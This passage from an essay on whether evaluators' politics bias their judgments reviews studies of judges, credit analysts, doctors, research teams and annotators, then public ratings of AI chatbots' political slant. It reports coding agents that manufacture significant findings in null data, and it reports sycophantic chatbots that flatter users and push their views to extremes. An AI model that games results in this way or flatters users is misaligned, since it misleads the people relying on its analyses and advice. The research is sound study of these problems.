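| Jail strip-searched everyone it admitted | 231 | Ruled against the policy | Student arrested at a protest: 84% | Armed robber: 50% |
| Bankrupt borrower had run up a card debt | 201 | Cancelled the debt | Trip to care for a sick mother: 52% | Spring break holiday: 32% |
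| Employer found drugs after a disputed drug test | 366 | Admitted the evidence | Marijuana: 44% | Heroin: 55% |
| Factory owner poisoned a swimmer by polluting a lake | 391 | Median punitive damages | Owner from the judge's state: $1 million | Owner from another state: $1.5 million |

The visa case is the clearest. Both men did the same thing to their passports, and their motives were irrelevant under the statute. Federal judges could properly consider motive in sentencing, and on average they gave the father a shorter sentence. But sympathy also affected how they read the statute. The difference was 16 points, so most judges would have ruled the same way for either man. The evidence on drugs is weaker because the 11-point difference was only marginally significant. Excluding one group of judges, who had read a version with less heroin and no sign of sales to schoolchildren, raised the difference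 to 14 points and made it significant.

Judges' political affiliation made no significant difference wherever Wistrich and colleagues tested it, and Republicans and Democrats leaned towards the same people. The findings can therefore be consistent with those of Kahan and colleagues, whose measure would be zero if every judge favoured the dying accountant. Judges can be free of partisan bias and still be unable to ignore something they should.

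Kahan and colleagues question whether some of these judges bent the law. The marijuana statute protected people with a "serious or debilitating" condition, which fit the accountant much better than the teenager. In the bankruptcy case, the borrower's reason for the trip could help a judge decide whether to believe a denial of fraud. These are fair points about two of the six experiments, but they do not explain the visa case. Nor do they explain the strip search case, where judges had to decide whether the policy was lawful for everyone, not just for the person suing.

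In *Why Choose?*, a response to the study, Maroney accepts that the study offers strong evidence that liking or disliking someone can sway legal rulings. She argues, however, that the choice between heart and head is a false one and that the experiments do not address judicial emotion more broadly.

Expertise did not reliably stop sympathy from influencing judges. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials dismissed the charge against the two marijuana defendants at nearly the same rate, 74% and 76%. But judges in New York City's criminal court, who also specialise, dismissed it 38% of the time for the teenager and 81% of the time for the accountant. The borrower's story also influenced bankruptcy judges, who routinely decide whether to cancel debts.

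Reframing the case may have reduced the influence of sympathy. When the student sued over the strip search on behalf of everyone the jail had searched, support for her fell from 84% to 65%, while support for the armed robber stayed at about 50%. The gap between them shrank from 34 points to 14. Wistrich and colleagues suspect that the group lawsuit reminded judges of the other prisoners their ruling would affect. The narrowing was only marginally significant, so the idea needs another test. In an earlier version, 60 Ohio appeals judges also did not show the expected sympathy. They ruled for a nun arrested at an anti-war protest less often than for a robber, although that difference could be due to chance.

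### Information that judges should not use

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski had earlier tested whether judges could disregard information that the law did not allow them to use. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), this information included a private conversation between a lawyer and client and the sexual history of an alleged rape victim. Judges often had trouble disregarding it, even after ruling it inadmissible themselves. They did better with a confession that the police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer.

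That success may depend on the crime. In later work that Wistrich and colleagues describe, judges found it harder to disregard a confession obtained through severe police misconduct when the crime was murder than when it was robbery. The rule on confessions is the same for both crimes, but following it feels worse when a murderer might go free.

Short written cases might exaggerate these problems, because judges normally have more time and material. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges nearly an hour to decide a realistic appeal from an international criminal tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn varied the strength of the precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The irrelevant facts influenced the rulings, but the precedent had no detectable effect. The judges did not mention those facts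 in their written reasons.

The sample was small, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of precedent. Still, the mismatch between rulings and reasons suggests that auditors who rely on evaluators' explanations could miss bias. An evaluator can give a sincere, well-argued justification for a score that would have been different if the answer had supported the other side.

### The death penalty and the 25 experiments

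Another experiment found that politics influenced judges' answers to one legal question but not to a closely related one. Richard Redding and N. Dickon Reppucci (1999) gave judges and law students social science studies about whether the death penalty deters crime. According to Kahan and colleagues' summary, both groups' politics predicted whether they would treat the studies as decisive in judging whether the death penalty is constitutional. Politics also predicted the students' views on whether a court should admit the studies as evidence, but not the judges' views.

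Kahan and colleagues take the second result as support for their own. Rules about evidence leave less room for a judge's values than the question of whether a punishment is constitutional, which the law makes partly moral. They also point out that a judge who gives little weight to an unwelcome study is not necessarily biased. The judge may have read better research that points the other way, or think that deterrence has little to do with what the Constitution permits.

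These are reasonable defences of an individual judge, but they are less reassuring about the group, because the weight judges gave to research still followed their politics. The experiment cannot show how much of that came from legal philosophy and how much from motivated reasoning. A better test would give each judge a study with the same methods but randomly reversed results.

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2017), in *Judicial Politics and Decisionmaking*, analysed the largest body of experimental evidence, 25 experiments on more than 2,200 judges. They conclude that a judge's ideology matters "but only very little". Its overall effect on rulings in bankruptcy, criminal and civil cases was nonexistent or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

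A quarter of a standard deviation is not always small, however. When judges split evenly over a yes-or-no ruling, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, and a quarter of that is about 12 points. Sunstein and colleagues found a party effect of 13 points in contested appeals, so the upper end of the experimental results may be close to the voting results. The researchers describe the two very differently, partly because they had different expectations. An effect of 12 points seems small to someone who expected judges to be "politicians in robes", but large to someone who expected politics to have no influence.

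### Why the experiments and the voting studies disagree

Kahan and colleagues think the voting studies are at fault for two main reasons, one of which is case selection. In their hypothetical, judges of every ideology would agree about 99.99% of potential disputes, so people never take those disputes to court. A study of only the remaining 0.01% would greatly exaggerate the influence of ideology on judging.

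Some researchers have replied that if selection worked as the theory says, plaintiffs would win about half of their cases, which they do not. Kahan and colleagues find this unconvincing because selection can distort the sample whatever the win rate is. They also cite a better reply by the legal scholar Richard Revesz. If all the judges on a court lean the same way, people who expect to lose because of that leaning will not sue, and the remaining cases will understate the influence of ideology.

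Because panels are assigned at random, differences in which disputes are appealed cannot by themselves explain why all-Republican and all-Democratic panels decide similar appeals differently. Those differences do limit how far the result applies to disputes that never reach an appeals court. Cohen found that panels also differ in routine and unpublished cases, which makes it harder to confine the effect to a few exceptional disputes.

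The other criticism, which is close to Gillman's, is that voting studies treat judges' values as ideology even when the law calls for judges to apply them. US antitrust law prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade" without defining the phrase. Justice William Douglas thought the law should prevent economic power from becoming too concentrated, while the judge and scholar Robert Bork thought it should protect consumers. Both views suited the politics of the men who held them but were also ordinary legal arguments, made openly.

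Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, two prominent researchers on judicial voting, acknowledge that competing legal theories might explain some of the differences between Republican and Democratic appointees. But those theories do not easily explain two other findings. Clark and colleagues found a wider ideological gap in decisive votes, and Cohen and Dehejia found that appeals judges favour trial judges of their own party, even in routine cases. Both effects are modest, so legal theories may still explain much of the party effect, though perhaps not all of it.

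The experiment by Kahan and colleagues used only two short cases, and its margins of error are wide. The judges' average shift of −5 points, give or take 12, is compatible with a true shift of up to 7 points towards their own side. That range includes 6.4 points, Clark and colleagues' estimate of the extra ideological gap in decisive votes. Kahan and colleagues calculate that their data fit a true shift of zero about 20 times better than a shift of 10 points, but less than three times better than a shift of 5. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that judges are less biased than the public in cases like these, but fairly weak evidence that they have no bias.

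The judges were also volunteers who had accepted invitations to join a study of legal reasoning, and judges who are confident of their impartiality may have been more willing to accept. None of them sat on a federal court, the setting for most research on party effects. Their rulings would not lead to a fine for leaving water in the desert or set a precedent for other courts, and no colleague had to agree with them. If judges become more ideological when more depends on their decision, an experiment without real consequences will tend to miss that effect.

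The most important difference may be what the judges had to decide. The littering problem depended on what "debris" means, and judges of any ideology can answer that without first deciding how much immigration the country should have. An appeals court reviewing an affirmative action programme or a police search often has to weigh one value against another. Kahan and colleagues deliberately excluded such questions because they wanted to test for bias that no legal theory could justify. A judge could therefore show no bias on their test and still have a strongly liberal or conservative voting record.

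The lawyers' answers in Littering show how this can happen. Among hierarchical individualists, 40% found a violation by the aid workers and 33% by the fence builders, compared with 33% and 25% of egalitarian communitarians. With so few lawyers in each group, these differences may be due to chance. If they were real, a voting study would show an ideological gap of 7 or 8 percentage points, but the measure used by Kahan and colleagues would show almost no bias, because the gap was about the same in both cases.

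Evaluators of chatbots face both kinds of question. Checking whether an answer on gun control presents an argument from each side is closer to deciding what "debris" means, whereas deciding whether a fringe view belongs in the answer requires weighing values. The experiments give some reason to trust trained people with the first task, provided their training covers it. Kahan and colleagues suspect that experts in other fields, such as climate scientists, also resist political bias within their own subject, but say the best way to find out is to test those experts directly.

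## Evidence from other professions and from people who label text

Researchers have tested experts in several other fields, usually by comparing people with different politics who did the same work. Some of that work is closer to scoring a chatbot than judging a lawsuit is. A credit analyst places each company on a fixed scale, and a peer reviewer grades the quality of a written argument. The jobs also differ in how much they leave to individual judgment, so comparing them can help rubric writers judge whether ideology matters less when instructions are tighter.

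### Credit analysts and the president's party

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a company is to repay its debts. Agencies use a scale of 21 grades, from AAA down to D, and call each step a notch. In *Partisan Professionals*, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2019) looked up the party registration of 557 analysts who rated 1,984 American companies for the three big agencies, Fitch, Moody's and S&P, between 2000 and 2018.

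They compared analysts rating the same company in the same quarter, so differences between companies cannot explain their results. They also looked at how each group's ratings changed when the president's party changed. If Republican analysts are always stricter than Democratic ones, that difference cancels out, just as general severity about littering cancels out in the measure Kahan and colleagues used for judges.

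Analysts whose party did not hold the presidency lowered ratings by 0.013 notches more per quarter than their colleagues did, or about 11% of the average quarterly change in a rating. Over a four-year term, the difference adds up to 0.21 notches, as if one company in five had a rating one notch lower because of its analyst's party. The effect on any one rating is small, but a company's shares fall by about 1.9% in the three days around a downgrade, and Kempf and Tsoutsoura found little sign that investors discount downgrades by analysts from the party out of power. They estimate that replacing an analyst from the president's party with one from outside it lowers a company's market value by $89 million to $107 million over a presidential term.

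Analysts' politics seems to have affected their ratings through their view of the economy, even though rating a manufacturer's debt is not an obviously political task. In an online survey, Democratic and Republican analysts assessed current economic conditions very differently, as the public does. The president's party made no difference to ratings of companies that depend little on the economic cycle, and it mattered more in periods when ordinary Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the economy.

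Kempf and Tsoutsoura conclude that the analysts sincerely disagreed about what a president's policies would do to companies. A Democrat who believes that Democratic policies help growth should be more optimistic under a Democratic president, so the change in ratings is not by itself evidence of motivated reasoning. But it shows that political beliefs can affect scores on a subject few people would call political. Someone checking a chatbot's answer for accuracy could likewise be influenced by their political beliefs when judging a claim about whether the economy is doing well.

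The result also suggests that feedback is not enough to remove partisan differences. Analysts eventually learn something about how accurate their ratings were from which companies default, and accuracy affects their careers, yet their ratings still differed by party.

### Doctors, guns and elective treatment

Doctors often advise patients on subjects that divide the parties. Hersh and Goldenberg (2016), in *Democratic and Republican physicians provide different care on politicized health issues*, used voter records to find the party of more than 20,000 primary care doctors, then surveyed a sample of them. According to MinnPost (2016), 233 of the 1,529 doctors they contacted completed the survey.

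The doctors each read short descriptions of nine healthy new patients. For each patient, they rated the seriousness of the problem from 1 to 10 and said how likely they were to respond in various ways. Three of the patients raised politically charged subjects. One had two small children and a gun at home, one used marijuana about three times a week, and one had had two abortions in the past five years. The other six raised subjects that the researchers considered less partisan, such as tobacco, depression and riding a motorcycle with or without a helmet.

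Democratic doctors were more worried about the gun, and Republican doctors about the marijuana and the abortions. Democrats tended to advise the parent to remove the gun from the home, while Republicans were more likely to stress storing it safely. Republicans were also more likely to urge the marijuana user to cut down, and to bring up the mental health effects of abortion. These differences remained after Hersh and Goldenberg adjusted for the doctor's gender and churchgoing.

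Party also made a difference on some of the other six subjects, where the researchers had not expected it to. Doctors of both parties considered sex with sex workers about equally serious, but Republicans were more likely to bring up the legal risks and the harm to relationships. PsyPost describes a later analysis, apparently of the same survey, which found that Democratic doctors were less likely to discuss the health risks of obesity.

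Medicine has an outside standard for some of the answers, which studies of judges' votes lack. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises that not owning a gun is the best protection against gun injuries, so the Democratic doctors were closer to professional guidance on that patient. In 2008 a task force of the American Psychological Association found no credible evidence that a single abortion causes mental health problems in adult women, which gives little support to the Republican doctors' warning. But guidance does not settle everything a doctor has to decide, and safe storage may be the more useful advice for a parent who will never give up the gun.

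The survey was small, most of the doctors contacted did not answer, and Democrats answered more often than Republicans. It also recorded what doctors said they would do with imaginary patients. Woojin Kim, a political economist at Stanford, has since studied what doctors did with real ones. According to Gelfand (2025), *Partisan Polarization Has Crept Into the Doctor's Office*, Kim used Medicare claims from 1999 to 2019 (Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over) and identified the party of about 309,000 doctors from their political donations.

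At the start of the period, Republican and Democratic doctors billed Medicare similar amounts per patient. By 2019, Republicans were billing about 13% more, or $70 per patient a year. Part of that gap came from where doctors worked and what they specialised in. Among doctors in the same place and specialty who were treating the same condition, the gap was about 6%.

Most of this spending had nothing to do with guns, drugs or abortion. Woojin Kim also checked whether Republican doctors were more motivated by money, and found that doctors of both parties responded equally to more profitable drugs. He attributes the gap to beliefs about what care is appropriate. For example, recent generations of Republican doctors were more likely to prescribe chemotherapy in the last two weeks of a patient's life, when it is hard on the patient and rarely helps much. These doctors may put more weight on a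 small chance that the patient will live longer.

Doctors who give money to politicians are probably more partisan than those who don't, and Woojin Kim could identify a party for only 28% of the doctors in his sample, so the gap across the whole profession may be smaller. He is also cautious about the cause, because younger Republican and Democratic doctors increasingly trained at different medical schools and may have learned different habits there. Professional training can help people of different politics reach similar decisions, as it seems to have done for judges reading a statute, but it can also widen their differences if each side trains separately.

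### Seventy-one teams and one set of data

Social scientists who study policy have more freedom than analysts or doctors because they design their own methods. In one experiment, Nate Breznau and two colleagues gave 158 researchers in 71 teams the same survey data and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before they began, the researchers said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

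Breznau and his colleagues originally concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain this spread. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. They argue that the first analysis should not have held the teams' methods constant. If ideology leads a team to choose a method, and the method produces the result, comparing only teams with the same method hides ideology's influence.

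The argument is sound and also applies to evaluating chatbots. Suppose that liberal and conservative evaluators write different rubrics, but everyone who uses a given rubric gives the same scores. A study that compared only people using the same rubric would find no political difference, even though the evaluators' politics had determined which rubric they used.

The average estimates of the pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams were close, at 0.014 and −0.019. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, statistical skill, experience and size, the gap grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031). A gap that size would move a team from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd.

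They traced much of it to five design decisions. Teams had to decide, for instance, whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country or by the number arriving each year, and whether to combine attitudes to health, jobs and other programmes into a single score. No single decision mattered much, but some combinations tended to produce negative results and others positive ones. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each of the 58 combinations teams had used, and concluded that the choice of combination accounted for 68% of the gap.

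That figure is partly circular. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. When only one team used a combination, the combination's average is that team's own result, so the two always match.

The gap is also in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but found that they depend on how Borjas and Breznau sorted the teams by discipline. The adjustment compares teams with a similar mix of disciplines. Four teams, with 80 estimates in total, were alone in their categories, which in effect removed them from the analysis. Their results went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include these teams, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

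Auspurg and Brüderl call this a coding error. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that the accusation is false and that the critique does not require them to change their conclusions. Borjas and Breznau found an effect of ideology, at a lenient standard of significance, in 88% of the 883 versions of the analysis they ran. Auspurg and Brüderl found one in only 3 of 84, according to the essay *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. These counts cannot settle the dispute because each side chose which versions to run.

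Auspurg and Brüderl make the stronger case. Sorting teams into narrow categories may be defensible, but a finding that disappears when four of 71 teams are added back to the analysis is too weak to rely on. Borjas and Breznau had themselves described their analysis as exploratory. A weak finding doesn't show that the researchers were neutral, because only nine of the teams were anti-immigration, which makes even a fairly large bias hard to detect.

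Another problem, raised in a reader's comment on the essay, is that it isn't obvious which result each side wanted. Some libertarians favour immigration partly because they expect it to weaken support for the welfare state, while many academics on the left would welcome the opposite finding. If pro-immigration researchers hoped for different answers, their biases could cancel out in the average.

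Researchers can rerun an AI agent that analyses data to see what it would have done with slightly different data, which they can't do with a human team. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four such agents for a compelling finding in simulated data where every true effect was zero. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the roughly 5% expected from testing one hypothesis chosen in advance.

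Gunsilius and colleagues also gave an agent data on immigration and support for welfare, and reran it on different parts of the data. The agent, GPT-6-Luna, had explicitly tried to restrain its search for results, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose the same analysis again when that analysis looked significant. This is a preference for significant results, not for a political side, but it suggests that an evaluator's good intentions may not be enough. Fixing the whole analysis in advance would remove the problem, but it would also remove the flexibility that makes the agents useful.

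### Reviewers who grade the same paper

Peer review, in which researchers assess a study before a journal publishes it, is closer to scoring chatbots. Reviewers judge the quality of a text, often on a subject they have views about. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments in which reviewers received studies that were identical except for their conclusions.

In the older of two experiments, psychologists reviewed a paper about students who had occupied a university building. Depending on the version, the activists had either better or worse psychological well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the paper more highly when the activists came out better, so they failed the same kind of swap test as the one for gun control answers. In the other experiment, Norwegian researchers assessed an invented study of relations between majority and minority groups. Those who read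 a version with a left-liberal conclusion thought its research design was better, although the design was the same in every version.

The Norwegian result would be hard to spot in ordinary reviewing, because reviewers who lean the same way will tend to agree about which papers are good, just as judges on one-party panels tend to agree about appeals.

The 71 immigration teams also graded one another's methods, under better conditions because each referee read a description of the method without knowing who had written it or what result it had produced. Methods from moderate teams scored highest, at 0.35 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. Far more teams were pro-immigration than anti-immigration, so referees who favoured their own side should have pushed the pro-immigration scores up, yet those scores were the lowest.

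Hiding the results probably helped, since referees cannot reward a conclusion they can't see. They may still have guessed what a method would find. They may also have preferred conventional methods, which Borjas and Breznau accept are not always the most accurate. The position a chatbot's answer takes usually can't be hidden from evaluators, because it is part of what they are reading.

### Labelling news about a war

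Many AI projects depend on annotators, who sort texts into categories used to train or test models. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had three annotators label about 15,000 headlines and Facebook posts on the war between Israel and Hamas. The written guidelines listed seven labels, including "unbiased", "biased against Israel", "biased against Palestine" and "unclear". The annotators labelled each text independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and met weekly to review difficult cases.

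Banik and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators scored between 0.65 and 0.68, which is respectable for seven categories and such a divisive subject. If they would have agreed on 30% of the texts by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.66 would mean that they agreed on about 76%.

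The annotators' agreement does not show that they set their politics aside, because Banik and colleagues do not report what they thought about the conflict. Three people with the same sympathies could agree just as often. The weekly meetings may also have taught them to agree, whether or not the view they settled on was fair to both sides. The guidelines defined "unbiased" as reporting that represents all sides fairly and avoids loaded language, and they counted negative framing of Israel as "biased against Israel". But they left annotators with the hardest task, which was deciding what counted as negative framing. A headline about civilians killed by an Israeli air strike is bad news for Israel however carefully a journalist words it. Annotators with different views of the war might sincerely disagree about whether it is negative framing or plain reporting.

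Banik and colleagues varied the instructions for AI models rather than for people. GPT-5, now an older model, reached a kappa of about 0.34 with the human labels when given only the names of the seven categories. Adding definitions improved agreement substantially. Definitions also helped RoBERTa, an older and much simpler model, although its kappa was still only 0.13. Clearer instructions can therefore bring one evaluator's labels closer to another's, but they may not do the same for evaluators with opposing politics.

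### Tight instructions and shared habits

If ideology matters more when instructions are looser, political differences should be smallest in jobs that leave the least to individual judgment. Here is what is decided in advance in each kind of work and what is left to the person doing it.

| Work | Settled in advance | Left to the individual | Political difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges reading a statute in an experiment | The facts and the wording of the law | What one phrase means | None detected |
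| Analysts rating a company | The scale and the company's accounts | How the economy will affect the company | Small, and absent for companies that depend little on the economy |
| Doctors treating older patients | The condition and the clinical guidelines | Whether treatment is worthwhile | Moderate, and larger for elective procedures |
| Teams analysing immigration data | The data and the hypothesis | Nearly every choice of method | Disputed |
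| Reviewers grading a paper | The text | What counts as good research | Scores depended on the paper's conclusion |
| Annotators labelling war news | Seven labels with definitions | What counts as fair or negative | Not measured |

The rows can't be ranked by size because they use different units, such as notches and dollars per patient. Comparisons within a single profession are more informative. The best is Woojin Kim's finding that Republican doctors outspend Democratic ones especially on elective procedures, where doctors have more discretion. But patients' wishes also count for more in elective treatment, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of doctors' discretion.

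The judges don't fit the simple form of the hypothesis. The littering law left them plenty of discretion, yet they did not divide as the public did, perhaps because they shared a way of reading statutes that settled what the text left open. The doctors did divide, even though clinical guidelines advised against some of the treatments that Republican doctors were more likely to give. Republican doctors also tend to put less weight on guidelines and more on a doctor's own judgement. Politics can therefore affect how willing people are to follow an instruction as well as how they read it.

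The evidence better fits the view that ideology has most influence when a political belief has some bearing on the answer and neither the instructions nor a shared professional habit settles it. This would explain why analysts of both parties agree about companies whose performance doesn't depend on the economy. Scoring chatbots for neutrality meets both conditions unless the rubric is very specific, because the subject is political and raters have no long-established shared habits.

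The direct test would be to randomly assign raters of known politics a loose or a tight rubric and have them all score the same answers. The effect of the tighter rubric would be the gap between Republican and Democratic raters under the loose rubric minus the gap under the tight one. If the gap were 20 percentage points under the loose rubric and 8 under the tight one, the tighter rubric would have reduced it by 12 points.

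Measuring overall agreement instead could give the wrong answer. Suppose half of the raters find a loose rubric so confusing that they score at random, while the other half divide by party with a gap of 20 points. The random scores reduce the measured gap to 10 points. If a clearer rubric then gets everyone to pay attention, the measured gap doubles to 20 although nobody has become more partisan. Clearer instructions can also reduce careless errors and raise kappa without changing the difference between the parties.

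## How people of different politics rate AI answers

Surveys of the public show how much politics affects ratings when raters have no training or rubric. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) ran the survey of 10,007 Americans behind Polarization Research Lab's dashboard. They put questions on 30 political topics, including school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. Each respondent made 18 assessments, for a total of 180,126. Respondents saw the answers in pairs, without the models' names, so they could not react to a company's reputation.

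### How the slant score works

In this survey, an answer is neutral if people do not see it as favouring either party. Respondents said whether each answer was slanted and in which direction, and the researchers averaged these judgements to score each model.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes two AI answers to the question of whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and respondents rated its answer left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and said there was no consensus, and respondents rated its answer neutral.

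An average like this depends on who does the rating. In the invented example below, a judgement of Democratic slant counts as −1, no slant as 0 and Republican slant as +1.

| | Democratic raters | Republican raters | Panel with equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| Model B | +0.05 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Difference between the models | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Democrats and Republicans both place model A 0.15 points to the left of model B, but they disagree about where neutral is. Democrats think model B leans slightly towards Republicans, while Republicans think it leans clearly towards Democrats. A company could make either model look more neutral by recruiting more Democratic raters, but this would not change which model scored further left.

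### What Democrats, Republicans and independents saw

For 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times Google's. Average ratings for Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

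Respondents of both parties rated models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, as the second most left-leaning, although Musk has often complained about "woke" AI. Hiding the models' names probably affected this result, since many people would have expected the opposite.

Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round of the survey, which covered models released by late summer 2025. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did in each of the five major models, but Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in three of them. Respondents as a whole saw a noticeable left-wing slant in every model except Google's Gemini, and the strongest in xAI's Grok.

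Many Democrats recognised that left-leaning answers were slanted towards their own side, though they had no training and nothing to gain from admitting it. This is good evidence that people don't judge slant only by whether they agree with an answer. If they did, Democrats would have called those answers neutral.

However, raters may find it fairly easy to recognise the direction of a slant. Someone who knows that Democrats are more likely to oppose the death penalty can label an argument for abolition as left-leaning without judging whether it is fair. Judging how strong a slant is, or when an answer stops being slanted, is harder, and raters from the two parties disagreed on those questions. A company can therefore probably use raters of either party to learn which of its models leans further left, but it needs to say who did the rating if it advertises a model as neutral.

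### Asking the models to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to take a neutral stance and asked people to judge the new answers. Respondents saw less slant in them, especially Republicans, and rated their quality higher. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful", so some of the improvement may come from tone. A model could add "this is a complex issue" to a one-sided answer without adding an argument for the other side, and the survey did not measure how many respondents would notice. Researchers could test this by adding the cautious phrases to some answers, the missing arguments to others and both to a third group, then comparing the ratings.

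A model's slant also depends on what else it has been told to do. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the Washington Post test in which Schaul sorted answers by hand. Removing the newspaper's 30-word limit reduced the share of ChatGPT answers with only left-leaning arguments to 62%, and removing the rest of the newspaper's standing instructions reduced it to 34%. A model limited to 30 words has little room to present a second side, so a rater could judge those short answers correctly and still misrepresent the answers ordinary users receive.

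### Do people see bias in balanced answers?

Partisans sometimes see balanced news coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. If people reacted this way to chatbots, partisans on both sides would see balanced answers as biased against them.

For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 7,434 Americans. They took 200 questions on 20 divisive issues from Reddit posts and generated eight answers to each. Five were the ordinary answers of different models. They had GPT-5.4 write the other three, one arguing for a policy, one arguing against it, and one giving each side a short paragraph before acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers grouped participants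 by their position on the issue, not by party, so a Republican who supports legal abortion counted as a supporter on that issue.

Approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average between the two sides, and it was less than 10% lower than approval of answers that argued only for the participant's own side. The second comparison matters because the two sides could have given similar ratings while both disliking the balanced answers. Most people did not seem to mind reading a paragraph for the other side. The test used one tidy format on questions about values, so the result might not hold for a longer answer that gave one side more space because its evidence was stronger.

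The ordinary answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from liberals than from conservatives, but Grok's did not. Grok had ranked furthest left in Hall's survey only months earlier. The two surveys used different models, questions and measures, so Grok may not have changed as much as this suggests, but a slant score should clearly be applied only to the model version it describes.

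Stray and colleagues also asked participants whether each answer was biased, was fair, summarised the issue well and included their own view. These ratings all correlated strongly with approval, and the researchers concluded that the questions measure one underlying thing, a partly ideological approval of the answer. Someone asked whether an answer is biased may therefore be largely reporting whether they like it.

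This complicates Hall's inference that Americans do not want chatbots that flatter their politics. Hall bases it on the finding that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted than to those they saw as slanted. But if people tend to call an answer unslanted because they like it, those answers will get high ratings whatever people want from a chatbot. The results of Stray and colleagues are better evidence that people accept balance, because the researchers, not the raters, decided which answers were balanced.

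Even so, people who accept a balanced answer may not choose one. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked about a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the one that agreed. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. These conversations were not about politics, though, and people who want sympathy about a quarrel with a sister may still want balance on gun control.

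### When the chatbot agrees with the rater

Raters look less impartial in conversations about politics than in the surveys. In three experiments with 3,285 Americans, Steve Rathje and colleagues assigned people to chatbots that either validated or challenged their political views (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The first experiment covered gun control and used GPT-4o. The second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

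*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that people viewed chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased. Yet the researchers had told both kinds of chatbot beforehand how to treat the person's opinion. A gun owner and a gun control supporter could each talk to an agreeing chatbot, hear opposite arguments, and both judge it unbiased. Raters who did that would fail the swap test for gun control answers.

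The chatbots that agreed with people may have done more harm than the ratings reflect. They made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting facts for only one side. People were therefore least likely to notice bias in the conversations that pushed them further towards their existing views.

Differences between the tasks may partly explain why this finding seems to conflict with Democrats' recognition of left-leaning slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents read two answers to someone else's question and said whether each favoured a party, so they had something to compare and their own opinions were not involved. Rathje's participants had just told the chatbot their opinions, which it had then praised or disputed. They may also have understood "biased" to mean biased against them. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has yet given the same people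 both tasks, but it is a reason to have evaluators compare answers to prepared questions rather than chat with a model and report an impression.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), most participants also correctly perceived whether a fact-checking chatbot was designed to lean left or right. Even so, when they could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

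### What labels do to ratings

Users normally know which company made their chatbot, and many know something about its politics. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of this knowledge. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

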